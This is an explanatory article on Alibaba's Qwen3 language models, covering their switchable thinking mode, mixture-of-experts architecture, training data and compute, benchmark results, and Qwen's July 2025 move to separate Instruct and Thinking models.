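# Alibaba's Qwen3 models and their switchable thinking mode

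## What Alibaba released in April 2025 and what it disclosed

Qwen3 is a family of eight large language models that the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released on 28–29 April 2025 (the date depends on the time zone). Every model has a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, and the user picks which to use. In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, sometimes over thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). In non-thinking mode, it starts on the answer immediately. Qwen3 is a hybrid model because each model uses the same weights (the numbers, or parameters, that it learns in training) for both modes.

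Three months later the team dropped that design for three of the eight sizes. Between 21 July and 6 August 2025 it updated each of them as two separate models, one that always thinks and one that never does. Qwen3 is therefore a good case for studying whether one model should do both jobs, because the same team tried both approaches at the same sizes and published the weights each time.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models, released in September 2024, answered directly, while QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, reasoned at length. Before Qwen3, anyone who wanted both had to run two models and switch between them. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents removing the need to switch as a key innovation. Alibaba (2025) described Qwen3 as its first hybrid reasoning models and said the Qwen family had been downloaded more than 300 million times. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba rolls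 out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*, described the launch as part of the rush of Chinese releases that followed the success of DeepSeek, a rival Chinese lab.

### The eight models

| Model | Type | Total parameters | Active per token | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Dense | 0.6 billion | all | 32K |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dense | 1.7 billion | all | 32K |
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 4 billion | all | 128K |
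| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 8 billion | all | 128K |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 14 billion | all | 128K |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 32 billion | all | 128K |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture-of-experts | 30 billion | 3 billion | 128K |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Mixture-of-experts | 235 billion | 22 billion | 128K |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of them, and its name gives both the total and the active count. The flagship, 235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. Willison (2025), in *Qwen 3 offers a case study in how to effectively release a model*, expected the two smallest Qwen3 models to run on an iPhone and the 32B model to fit on a Mac with 64 GB of memory.

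Context length is the amount of text, including both prompt and answer, that a model can handle at once. Qwen listed the 4B model's context length as 32K tokens in the launch post and 128K in the technical report. The lower figure is the length of the longest texts the team trained the models on (32,768 tokens), and the higher is the limit after a method called YaRN extends it fourfold at the time of use (131,072 tokens). Performance drops at the longer setting, especially in small models. In non-thinking mode on RULER, a test of retrieving information from long inputs, the 4B model's score fell from 95.1 at 4K tokens to 66.0 at 128K, while the flagship's fell from 97.7 to 90.6.

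### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

An ordinary layer of a language model has two parts. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector (the list of numbers that stands for the token inside the model) on its own. In an MoE layer, many smaller networks, the "experts", take the place of the single feed-forward network. The flagship has 128 of them per layer. A small learned component, the router, computes a score for each expert from the token's vector $x$, and the model runs only the eight with the highest scores. It then adds up their outputs:

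$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top 8}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is a weight computed from its score. The model skips the other 120 experts for that token. Routing is repeated at each of the flagship's 94 layers, so two tokens in the same sentence can pass through very different sets of experts.

For each token, the model uses 8 of its 128 experts, or about 6%, but 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters, or about 9%. The share of parameters is higher because some parts of the model, such as attention, run for every token. The totals imply that roughly 8 billion parameters are always in use and 227 billion are in the experts. Using only some of the experts reduces computation but not memory. Any expert may be used for the next token, so all 235 billion parameters have to stay loaded, which takes about 470 GB at the usual two bytes each.

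Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the rest undertrained. Developers counter this with a penalty for uneven use. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team computed this penalty over the whole batch of training text, which lets some experts specialise in subjects such as code as long as use evens out across the batch. The team also dropped the "shared" experts, which ran for every token in its earlier MoE design.

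Before any training to follow instructions, the 30B-A3B model about matched the dense 14B model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (81.4 against 81.1), although the 14B model uses almost five times as many parameters per token. The 14B model scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (62.0 against 59.0).

### What the licence allows

All eight models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, as Qwen states in the project's code repository. The licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models, including commercially, provided they pass on the licence text and the required notices. A company can host the flagship and charge for access without paying Alibaba or asking its permission.

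Alibaba calls the release open source, but "open weights" is more exact. The repository has guides for running and fine-tuning the models and links to the weights, but no training data or pre-training code. Yang and colleagues write that they released the models "to facilitate reproducibility", which is fair for experiments that start from the finished weights, but nobody outside Alibaba could repeat the training.

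Alibaba released the largest Qwen3 model on the same licence terms as the smallest, but it has since tightened the terms for its largest open model. In August 2026 Qwen published the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B under a custom licence. This model has ten times the total parameters of the Qwen3 flagship, according to its model card. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 ...* (2026), which relied on other reports for the terms, reports that a business that sells the model as a service or runs an "AI work assistant" needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million in any twelve months. Internal use is exempt. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B stayed under Apache 2.0.

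### The training data

Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. It produces a base model, which the developer then trains further to follow instructions. Qwen3's two modes come from the same base model, so whatever pre-training included or omitted affects both modes alike.

Qwen reports about 36 trillion tokens of pre-training text, against 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, and 119 languages and dialects against 29. Earlier Qwen models cleaned up or wrote a good part of this text. The team used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, to extract text from a large number of PDF-like documents, then had Qwen2.5 clean up the result. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, this gave "trillions" of additional tokens. The team also had Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and coding versions write textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and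 code snippets across dozens of fields, which added trillions more.

Developers commonly decide how much of each kind of data to use by source, setting one share for the web and another for books, for example. The Qwen team instead labelled individual documents, totalling more than 30 trillion tokens, for educational value, field, domain and safety. It then trained small models on different mixes of the labelled documents and used the best mix for the large models. This is sensible, since a single website can hold both lecture notes and spam. The team doesn't report the best mix, or how much better it did than mixing by source.

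The team trained in three stages:

1. The general stage used over 30 trillion tokens, in stretches of 4,096 tokens, to teach language and general knowledge.
2. The reasoning stage used about 5 trillion tokens of higher quality, at the same length, with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. The team also lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) faster here.
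3. The long-context stage used hundreds of billions of tokens in stretches of 32,768. Three quarters of this material consisted of texts between 16,384 and 32,768 tokens long, and the rest ran from 4,096 to 16,384.

The training stage on long texts came last and was short, because attention takes more computation as texts get longer. Qwen3 encodes a token's position by rotating parts of its vector at different speeds. For this stage, the team slowed those rotations by raising their base setting from 10,000 to 1,000,000, so that positions tens of thousands of tokens apart would remain distinguishable.

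In the reasoning stage, Alibaba trained Qwen3's base model on some 5 trillion tokens weighted towards problem-solving, before training it to use either mode. This matters for the argument over the two modes because non-thinking mode also draws on that material.

### Two sums

Yang and colleagues give no figure for the total computation. A standard rule of thumb supplies an estimate: training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Two of them go on running the text through the model (one multiplication and one addition) and four on working out how to adjust the parameter. For the flagship this comes to

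$$6 \times (22 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. That is a little under half of $10^{25}$, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and puts extra duties on its provider, among them safety testing and incident reporting.

The estimate is rough and omits some computation that the Act counts, such as later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The computation for synthetic data can be bounded. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had written ten trillion tokens, it would have added about $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which would still leave the flagship well below the Act's threshold.

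The dense 32B model probably took more computation to train than the flagship. The same calculation gives $6.9 \times 10^{24}$ for the 32B model, because it uses all of its parameters on every token. It gives $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ for the older Qwen2.5-72B, which was trained on half as much data. If these figures are roughly right, the MoE design let Alibaba train a better flagship on twice as much text with less computation than the old one took.

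At the other end of the range, the 0.6B model was also trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. Using 3,000 times that ratio is an inefficient way to spend a training budget, but it makes more sense for a model meant for phones, where each answer must take little computation and training happens only once. The extra text seemed to help. The 0.6B base model scored 52.8 on MMLU and 32.4 on MATH, compared with 47.5 and 19.5 for Qwen2.5's 0.5B model. Some of that gain will have come from better data and a slightly larger model, and the published results aren't enough to separate the causes.

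### How good the base models were

The results Alibaba released on launch day came from its own tests and covered only three of the eight models, according to *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The technical report followed in May 2025 with results for all eight. These also came from the team's own tests, though the team used the same test procedure for its base models and their rivals.

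The headline comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, the strongest open base model of the time by the team's account, which has 671 billion parameters and 37 billion active ones. Qwen3's flagship base model came out ahead on 14 of 15 benchmarks with about a third of the total parameters. The size of the lead varied a great deal:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3-235B-A22B base | DeepSeek-V3 base |
|---|---|---|---|
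| EvalPlus | Writing short programs | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 71.8 | 62.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 68.2 | 59.8 |
| MMLU | Broad exam questions | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| MMMLU | MMLU in many languages | 86.7 | 85.9 |
| INCLUDE | Regional knowledge in many languages | 73.5 | 75.2 |

The lead is large in code and mathematics but very small in general knowledge. The model's only loss is on INCLUDE, which tests knowledge of particular regions in their own languages, even though Alibaba had just quadrupled the number of languages it covers. The smaller Qwen3-32B shows a similar pattern. Its base model beat Qwen2.5-72B's on 10 of 15 benchmarks, and four of its five losses were on MMLU, two variants of MMLU, and INCLUDE, all of which depend on stored facts. A smaller model can store fewer facts, and more reasoning data does not make up for that.

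The large gains in code and mathematics could reflect real improvement, which one would expect because the team deliberately added textbooks, worked questions and code in those fields. They could also come from contamination, which means that the training text included benchmark questions or close copies of them. Contamination inflates scores because the model can partly recall answers instead of working them out. MMLU, MATH and the school-mathematics test GSM8K have been public since 2021, and any large crawl of the web is likely to include some of their questions. Synthetic data could also contain them, since Qwen2.5 could have reproduced questions it had memorised when writing new exercises.

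The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives little information to settle whether benchmark questions leaked into the training data. When preparing examples for the first stage of reasoning training, the team removed answers that looked too similar to items it might use for validation. Yang and colleagues describe no such check for the 36 trillion tokens of pre-training text and give no cut-off date for it, so a reader can't tell which benchmarks were published too late to be included. These gaps are a reason to put more weight on the broad ranking than on the exact size of any lead, and to prefer tests that are newer than the model, but they aren't evidence that Qwen3's scores are inflated.

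### What the technical report leaves out

The data section has other gaps besides contamination. Yang and colleagues name kinds of text (books, code, multilingual material, scientific and technical writing) but not where it came from, so nobody outside can check whether the team had rights to the books or which websites it crawled. They also don't state how much of the corpus is synthetic. "Trillions" of tokens from PDFs and "trillions" more from Qwen2.5 could be a ninth of the corpus or more than half. They don't report the type or number of chips, or how long training took. The only compute figures they give are GPU-hours for a side experiment on the 8B model, and they don't name the GPU.

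Still, Alibaba disclosed less about some later models. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists that model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

The largest omission from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* is safety. Every main results table for the finished models has a block of "alignment tasks", but the report uses the term more narrowly than AI safety research, where alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend and to avoid doing harm. Of the five tests in the block, IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, for example on length or format. Arena-Hard and AlignBench measure how well its answers match what people prefer, and the last two grade its writing. None of the five checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions on making a weapon.

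Yang and colleagues report no results on whether the models refuse dangerous requests, how easily a user can talk them out of refusing, or whether they deceive. They list "safety" among the labels on the pre-training documents but don't explain what they removed based on that label. The closest they come to a safety result is an in-house test of whether a model notices that a question rests on a false premise. In the launch post, Qwen says the last stage of training served to "correct undesired behaviors", but doesn't list the behaviours.

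A hybrid model might well refuse a request in one mode and grant it in the other, because thinking mode produces a long stretch of reasoning that non-thinking mode does not. The report compares the modes on mathematics, code, languages and writing, but not on which requests they refuse. Because the weights are open, outside researchers can run that comparison themselves. But anyone can also fine-tune the refusals away, and Alibaba cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

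## The case for one model with two modes

The Qwen team argued for hybrid models mainly because reasoning uses a lot of tokens, and every token takes computation and time. A model that reasons for 8,000 tokens before a 500-token answer generates 17 times as much text as one that answers directly. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a hard proof, but not for "Where is Rome?". Cox and Soule, in *Bringing reasoning to Granite*, tried that question on two DeepSeek models. R1, which always reasons, took up to 50.9 seconds, while V3, which doesn't, gave nearly the same answer in 11.2. This was one informal test, but the difference adds up for software agents, which may call a model dozens of times to finish one task.

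Running two separate models avoids the waste too, but it takes twice the memory, or about 940 GB for two models of the Qwen3 flagship's size. The hardware is also harder to share, since a machine loaded with the reasoning model can't take extra load when simple questions surge. With a hybrid, the same machines handle both kinds of question, and a user can turn reasoning on for a single message mid-conversation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives cheaper and simpler deployment as a reason for combining the modes. In its launch post, Qwen put more weight on letting users choose a mode for each task or limit the amount of reasoning.

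The US company Anthropic had made much the same case two months earlier. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), published on 24 February, introduced what the company called the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Users could cap its thinking at any number of tokens up to 128,000, and paid the same price per token in both modes. Anthropic argued that people use a single brain for quick replies and deep reflection, so one model should handle both. The analogy is weak, because one model might still do each job worse than a specialized model would, but the practical argument about cost doesn't depend on it.

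### Was Qwen3 the first open hybrid?

Claude's weights are private, so Qwen3 could still have been the first hybrid that anyone could download. TechTalks' *Alibaba’s Qwen3* (2025) called the design "a first for open LLMs". In a conference talk reproduced in AI Engineer's *The Future of Qwen* (2025), Junyang Lin of the Qwen team said more cautiously that it "might be the first time in the open source community".

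IBM and Nvidia both introduced models with switchable reasoning before Alibaba did. IBM (2025) released Granite 3.2 on 26 February, two months before Qwen3. Its 2B and 8B language models came under the Apache 2.0 licence, and users could switch their reasoning on or off. VentureBeat (2025) noted that reasoning was an option within the Granite models, not a separate model. NVIDIA (2025) announced its Llama Nemotron reasoning models on 18 March. The accompanying paper, *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), describes them as "the first open-source models to support a dynamic reasoning toggle", but this is incorrect because Granite 3.2 had offered one about three weeks earlier.

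Qwen3 took the idea further than Granite 3.2, with much larger models and a token budget as well as a switch. Nvidia has kept the budget too, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a later open model family with "granular reasoning budget control".

### How the team trained both modes

Only the flagship and the dense 32B model went through all four stages of post-training. The first two stages taught the models to reason, and the last two added direct answers and broader skills.

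The team began by fine-tuning the base model on a small set of long worked solutions in mathematics, code, logic and science. Each problem came with a known answer or, for code, a set of tests. An older chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, helped the team remove problems whose answers were hard to check and problems it could solve without reasoning step by step, since easy problems can teach a model to guess. QwQ-32B, the team's earlier reasoning model, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem, and people checked its work where it kept failing. The team threw out solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork or a summary that didn't match the reasoning. It kept this stage short because it wanted the model to start reasoning at length but to make most of its improvement in the next stage.

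That next stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model's own answers receive scores and training strengthens the high-scoring behaviour. The team used 3,995 problems, each with an automatic check. The problems had to be new to the model, spread across many fields, and as hard as possible while still being learnable. The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares them with each other. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, apply the same method to Qwen3 models and write the comparison as

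$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average, and $\mathrm{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are right and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the team needed hard problems that the model could sometimes solve.

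Over 170 steps of this training, the flagship model's score on AIME'24 rose from 70.1 to 85.1. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, so the model answered four or five more questions correctly on an average attempt.

The third stage, thinking mode fusion, taught this reasoning model to answer directly as well. The team fine-tuned it on examples with and without reasoning. For the thinking examples, the team had the stage-two model answer the stage-one problems again and kept the good answers. Training the model on its own output made it less likely to lose the gains from RL. The non-thinking examples covered a wider range of tasks, including code, mathematics, creative writing, role-play and translation, with extra translation examples to improve performance in languages that have little training text.

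The team's two accounts differ on where the non-thinking answers came from. Qwen wrote in the launch post that the stage-two model generated the data for this stage. Yang and colleagues say this only about the thinking examples, and describe the non-thinking ones as "carefully curated". If the reasoning model wrote the non-thinking answers, non-thinking mode learned to give a reasoning model's conclusions without the working, whereas answers from an older chat model or human writers would have taught it their style and mistakes.

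The last stage was RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, using tools and answering from supplied documents. The team used three kinds of reward:

- Fixed rules scored anything a program could check, such as whether a reply kept to the required format.
- Where a reference answer existed, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared the model's reply with it and gave a score.
- For open-ended requests, a reward model scored the reply, using what it had learned from data on human preferences.

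Training rewarded the models for obeying the thinking switch, among other behaviours. The last two training stages slightly lowered the 32B model's scores on the hardest mathematics and coding tests, which the team says it accepted in return for versatility.

### The switch in a short conversation

A chat template is the fixed text format that wraps a conversation before the model reads it, with markers showing whose turn it is. In Qwen3's template, every reply starts with a think block, enclosed in opening and closing tags, and the answer follows it. The block contains the reasoning in thinking mode and is empty in non-thinking mode.

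Qwen's launch post gives an example with three user messages. The user first asks how many r's there are in "strawberries". Thinking is on by default, so the model should reason inside a think block before it answers (there are three). The user then asks about "blueberries" and adds the flag /no_think, so the model should leave the think block empty and go straight to its answer (two). Finally, the user writes "Really?" with the flag /think. The model should reason again, and it can recheck its count because it still sees the earlier messages.

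By the third message, the conversation contains both flags, which contradict each other, and the model follows the most recent one. The team taught it to do this by placing flags at random in longer training conversations and making each reply follow the latest flag. So a user who turns thinking off doesn't need to repeat the flag in every message.

Developers have a firmer control than /no_think, a setting called enable_thinking. When it is false, the template adds the empty think block right after the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continues as if its thinking were already over. Cho (2025), a developer who traced this to a line in the template, calls the method very smart because it exploits the fact that reasoning always starts at that point. With /no_think, the model has to produce the empty block itself, and it can fail to do so.

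Even the inserted empty block only works because of training. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode to imitate their own thinking mode. In up to 69.9% of replies, the retrained models wrote a second closing tag for the block the template had already closed, often after reasoning at length in the space meant for the answer. The original models never did this. They can still reason in non-thinking mode, but they have learned not to when the block is empty.

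### How the thinking budget works

A thinking budget is a cap on the number of reasoning tokens. In the talk that AI Engineer reproduces, Lin gave the example of a problem that takes 8,000 tokens to think through. A budget of 32,000 makes no difference, since the model finishes thinking at 8,000, but with a budget of 4,000 the software stops it halfway.

The software then inserts a sentence written as if the model had thought of it. The sentence begins "Considering the limited time by the user" and says that the model has to give its solution now. The software closes the think block, and the model writes an answer from whatever reasoning it has. Qwen's documentation shows how to do this with two calls to the model. The first generates text up to the budget. If the closing tag hasn't appeared by then, the program prepares the input for a second call, which generates the answer.

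The model gets no information about the cap until it reaches it, so it can't shorten its reasoning to fit. If the cap falls just before the decisive step, the user has paid for 4,000 tokens of reasoning and may still get a guess.

The team never trained the model on reasoning that had been cut short. Yang and colleagues say the ability to answer from such reasoning "emerges naturally" from thinking mode fusion, because a model that has learned to answer after full reasoning and after none can also cope with something in between. That is plausible, but they report no test of it. The obvious test would be to interrupt the stage-two model, which had not yet been through fusion, in the same way and compare the results. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether a thinking budget requires a hybrid model or would work with any reasoning model. This is a gap in the April argument, because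 Qwen presented better budget control as a major benefit of combining the modes.

Qwen3's scores rose with the thinking budget on all four tests the team tried, which cover mathematics, programming and science. Lin reported that AIME'24 scores went from just over 40 with a very small budget to more than 80 with 32,000 tokens. The lower figure is close to the flagship's score in non-thinking mode (40.1), as one would expect when the model has almost no room to reason. Lin advised finding the smallest budget that gives the accuracy an application needs. The team didn't publish similar curves for writing or everyday chat, where extra reasoning might help much less.

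### How the smaller models got both modes

The team didn't repeat the four stages for the other six models. It used distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The students first trained on answers the teachers had written in both modes, which gave them basic reasoning skills and the ability to switch modes. Then each student wrote its own answers, in one mode or the other, and trained to match a teacher's predictions for the same text. The teacher was either the 32B model or the flagship.

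In this second phase, student and teacher each assign a probability to every possible next token at each point in the student's answer. Training reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities, using a measure called the KL divergence. With the student's probabilities $p$ first and the teacher's $q$ second, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.51, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. The student gets this kind of correction at every token. In the RL stage on checkable problems, by contrast, an answer that runs to thousands of tokens earns a single score.

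The team compared the two methods on the 8B model, using only mathematics and code problems. Both runs started from the same student, which had already finished the first phase of distillation:

| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | – |
| With RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
| With distillation from the student's own answers | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

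Distillation produced a better model with a tenth of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to train the teacher, but Alibaba needed the teachers anyway and could spread that computation over six students. The saving also supports the case for a hybrid, because one distillation process per size passed on both modes, while separate models would have required twelve students instead of six.

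Yang and colleagues also claim that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. They cite a rise in the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 tries, from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME'24 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME'25, while RL left both unchanged. Each year's competition has 30 questions, so each gain is only one question, which is too little to show much.

Researchers outside Alibaba have measured similar scores for the finished 8B model. Alibaba's team reported 76.0 on AIME'24 with thinking and 29.1 without, while Adhinarta and colleagues measured 75.6 and 26.9.

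### What thinking adds and where it doesn't help

The flagship's scores in its two modes show how much the value of reasoning depends on the task:

| Test | What it measures | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'25 | Hard competition mathematics | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 80.3 | 37.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.1 | 62.9 |
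| MATH-500 | Easier competition mathematics | 98.0 | 91.2 |
| MMLU-Redux | Broad exam questions | 92.7 | 89.2 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard | Answers people prefer | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| RULER | Retrieval from long documents | 92.2 | 95.0 |

Thinking helps most on problems with many dependent steps, where one mistake makes the final answer wrong. On AIME'25, the model solves about 17 more of the 30 problems with thinking on. The gain is much smaller on MATH-500, probably because the model can still work through some steps in its answer in non-thinking mode, which is often enough for easier problems. GPQA-Diamond depends partly on scientific knowledge, and reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned.

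The programming gap is probably somewhat inflated. In non-thinking mode, the team used the test's official prompt, which tells the model to return only the program, but they removed that restriction in thinking mode. The non-thinking model therefore couldn't work through the problem in its answer before writing code.

Thinking made almost no difference to how well the models followed instructions or produced answers people like, and it made them worse on long documents. Yang and colleagues suggest that the long-document tasks don't need reasoning and that the extra text may interfere with retrieval. Consistent with this, all six models they tested averaged lower on RULER with thinking on. But they also capped reasoning at 8,192 tokens for this test, so some of the loss could come from reasoning that was cut off. On the longest documents, of 128K tokens, the 4B model did slightly better with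 thinking (67.2 against 66.0).

These results support the April argument that users shouldn't have to pay for reasoning on every question. They also show a limit of the design, which is that Qwen3 doesn't switch modes automatically to suit the question. Thinking is on by default, and the user or developer has to know when to turn it off.

Both modes were competitive by the standards of spring 2025. With thinking on, the flagship beat DeepSeek-R1 on 17 of 23 tests, and with it off, it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on 18 of 23. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Comparing Qwen3-32B with QwQ-32B, the team's dedicated reasoning model of the same size, is a better test of the hybrid idea. In thinking mode, Qwen3-32B won on 17 of 23 tests, so someone choosing a model in April 2025 gave up little by taking the hybrid. But Qwen3-32B also had a newer base model, which could have hidden any performance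 lost by combining the modes. To detect such a loss, the team would have to build a hybrid and two specialists from the same base.

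## The case for separate models

Qwen gave up the hybrid design less than three months after launching it. In a post on X on 21 July 2025, the team said that after talking with the community and thinking the matter through, it had "decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode" and would train Instruct and Thinking models separately "so we can get the best quality possible". VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 beats Kimi-2 and offers low compute version* quotes the post. An Instruct model replaces the April models' non-thinking mode, and a Thinking model their thinking mode.

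In its documentation, Qwen wrote that Instruct-only and Thinking-only models "are coming back". It credited users and "insights from further research" for the change, but didn't describe the research.

The flagship's Instruct version came out on the day of the announcement and its Thinking version on 25 July. The 30B-A3B pair followed on 30 and 31 July, and the 4B pair on 6 August. All six carry the suffix 2507, for July 2025. The Qwen team called the 4B pair the "final open release" of the series, so the other five sizes (0.6B, 1.7B, 8B, 14B and 32B) never got separate versions. The team gave no reason for stopping there.

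### What users gained and lost

The new models can handle 262,144 tokens of context without any extension method, twice what the April flagship could handle with one. Willison called this "a big jump" in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*. On 8 August Qwen added instructions for running the two larger sizes on inputs of up to a million tokens.

In exchange, users lost the ability to turn thinking on and off within one model. The Instruct models never produce a think block, and the Thinking models always do, because their chat template now adds the opening tag. A Thinking model's output therefore contains only the closing tag. Some software needs both tags to separate reasoning from answers, so Qwen's *Quickstart* told developers to use a parser written for DeepSeek-R1 while the team adapted its own.

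Anyone who wants both modes must again keep two models loaded, which takes twice the memory. Switching models in the middle of a conversation also takes more computation than switching modes within one model. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed, but a model with different weights can't use them and has to process the whole conversation again. With 200,000 tokens of context, the delay is noticeable.

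Some developers may have lost the switch without choosing to. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, lets users download a model by a short name. By August 2025, Ollama's name for the 30B-A3B model pointed to the new Thinking version, according to Qwen's repository. Someone who used the same name as in May could therefore get a model that no longer answers directly.

Qwen's own chat site still offered a "reasoning" option when Willison tried the 30B pair there in late July, presumably by sending each request to one model or the other. So a product can keep a switch without a hybrid model, as long as its operator can afford to run both.

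### How much the scores rose

Qwen published model cards that compare each new model with the matching mode of its April predecessor. For the smaller Thinking models, *Qwen3 30B A3B Thinking 2507 GPTQ Int8* and FriendliAI's *Qwen3 4B Thinking 2507 AWQ 4bit* reproduce the same comparisons. In the table, the April score comes before the arrow:

| Test | 235B-A22B Thinking | 30B-A3B Thinking | 4B Thinking |
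|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.8 → 84.4 | 78.5 → 80.9 | 70.4 → 74.0 |
| MMLU-Redux | 92.7 → 93.8 | 89.5 → 91.4 | 83.7 → 86.1 |
| GPQA | 71.1 → 81.1 | 65.8 → 73.4 | 55.9 → 65.8 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in more subjects) | 60.7 → 64.9 | 51.8 → 56.8 | 42.7 → 47.8 |
| AIME'25 | 81.5 → 92.3 | 70.9 → 85.0 | 65.6 → 81.3 |
| HMMT'25 (harder competition mathematics) | 62.5 → 83.9 | 49.8 → 71.4 | 42.1 → 55.5 |

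The new 4B model nearly matches the April flagship on AIME'25 (81.3 against 81.5) with about one sixtieth of the parameters. It does much worse than the flagship on SuperGPQA, which depends more on stored knowledge.

The Instruct models improved even more. Qwen reports these results for the flagship, and its cards for the 30B model and the 4B model show the same pattern:

| Test | 235B-A22B Instruct | 30B-A3B Instruct | 4B Instruct |
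|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75.2 → 83.0 | 69.1 → 78.4 | 58.0 → 69.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 89.2 → 93.1 | 84.1 → 89.3 | 77.3 → 84.2 |
| GPQA | 62.9 → 77.5 | 54.8 → 70.4 | 41.7 → 62.0 |
| SuperGPQA | 48.2 → 62.6 | 42.2 → 53.4 | 32.0 → 42.8 |

Scores rose even more in mathematics. Without a think block, the flagship went from 24.7 to 70.3 on AIME'25, and the 4B model from 19.1 to 47.4. The flagship also got better at following explicit instructions (83.2 to 88.7 on IFEval) and at writing answers people prefer (52.0 to 79.2 on a newer version of Arena-Hard). Of the 28 tests on its model card, its score fell only on Aider-Polyglot, which measures editing code in several programming languages (59.6 to 57.3).

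### Why the split can't take all the credit

The July models differ from the April ones in several ways besides dropping the hybrid design, so these tables don't measure how much that design hurt performance. A fair comparison would need a hybrid trained with the July methods, which Qwen hasn't published.

The most obvious difference is three more months of work. *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the updated training data and methods as undisclosed. It reports that the team used GSPO, a modified form of GRPO, for reinforcement learning. GSPO tracks how far the model's behaviour has shifted over a whole answer instead of token by token. A better training algorithm could raise a hybrid's scores too.

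The flagship's non-thinking score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 12.2 to 54.3, well above GPT-4o's 40.3. This also suggests new training data, because separating the two modes doesn't teach a model facts. Either the team trained the new model on far more factual material, or some test questions leaked into its training data.

Qwen also let the Thinking models use more tokens, up to 81,920 per answer on the hardest tests, whereas the April models were allowed 38,912 on AIME, according to the technical report. The April scores on the new model card match the technical report's to the decimal, so the team probably copied them without rerunning the old model at the higher limit. The extra tokens can't explain every gain, since the flagship gained ten points on GPQA, where the limit was still 32,768.

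Finally, the new Instruct flagship beats the April flagship on all four knowledge tests in the table, even with the April model in *thinking* mode. On GPQA, it scores 77.5 to the older model's 71.1. If the split had only undone some damage to the direct answers, those answers would probably not beat ones the old model had reasoned through at length, so better training is a simpler explanation.

### Reasoning inside the Instruct models' answers

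Another reason the Instruct scores are hard to interpret is that the models can work through a hard problem step by step in the answer itself. Qwen notes in its documentation that they "may use CoT (chain-of-thoughts) automatically for complex tasks". "Non-thinking" therefore refers more to the lack of a think block than to the amount of reasoning in the reply.

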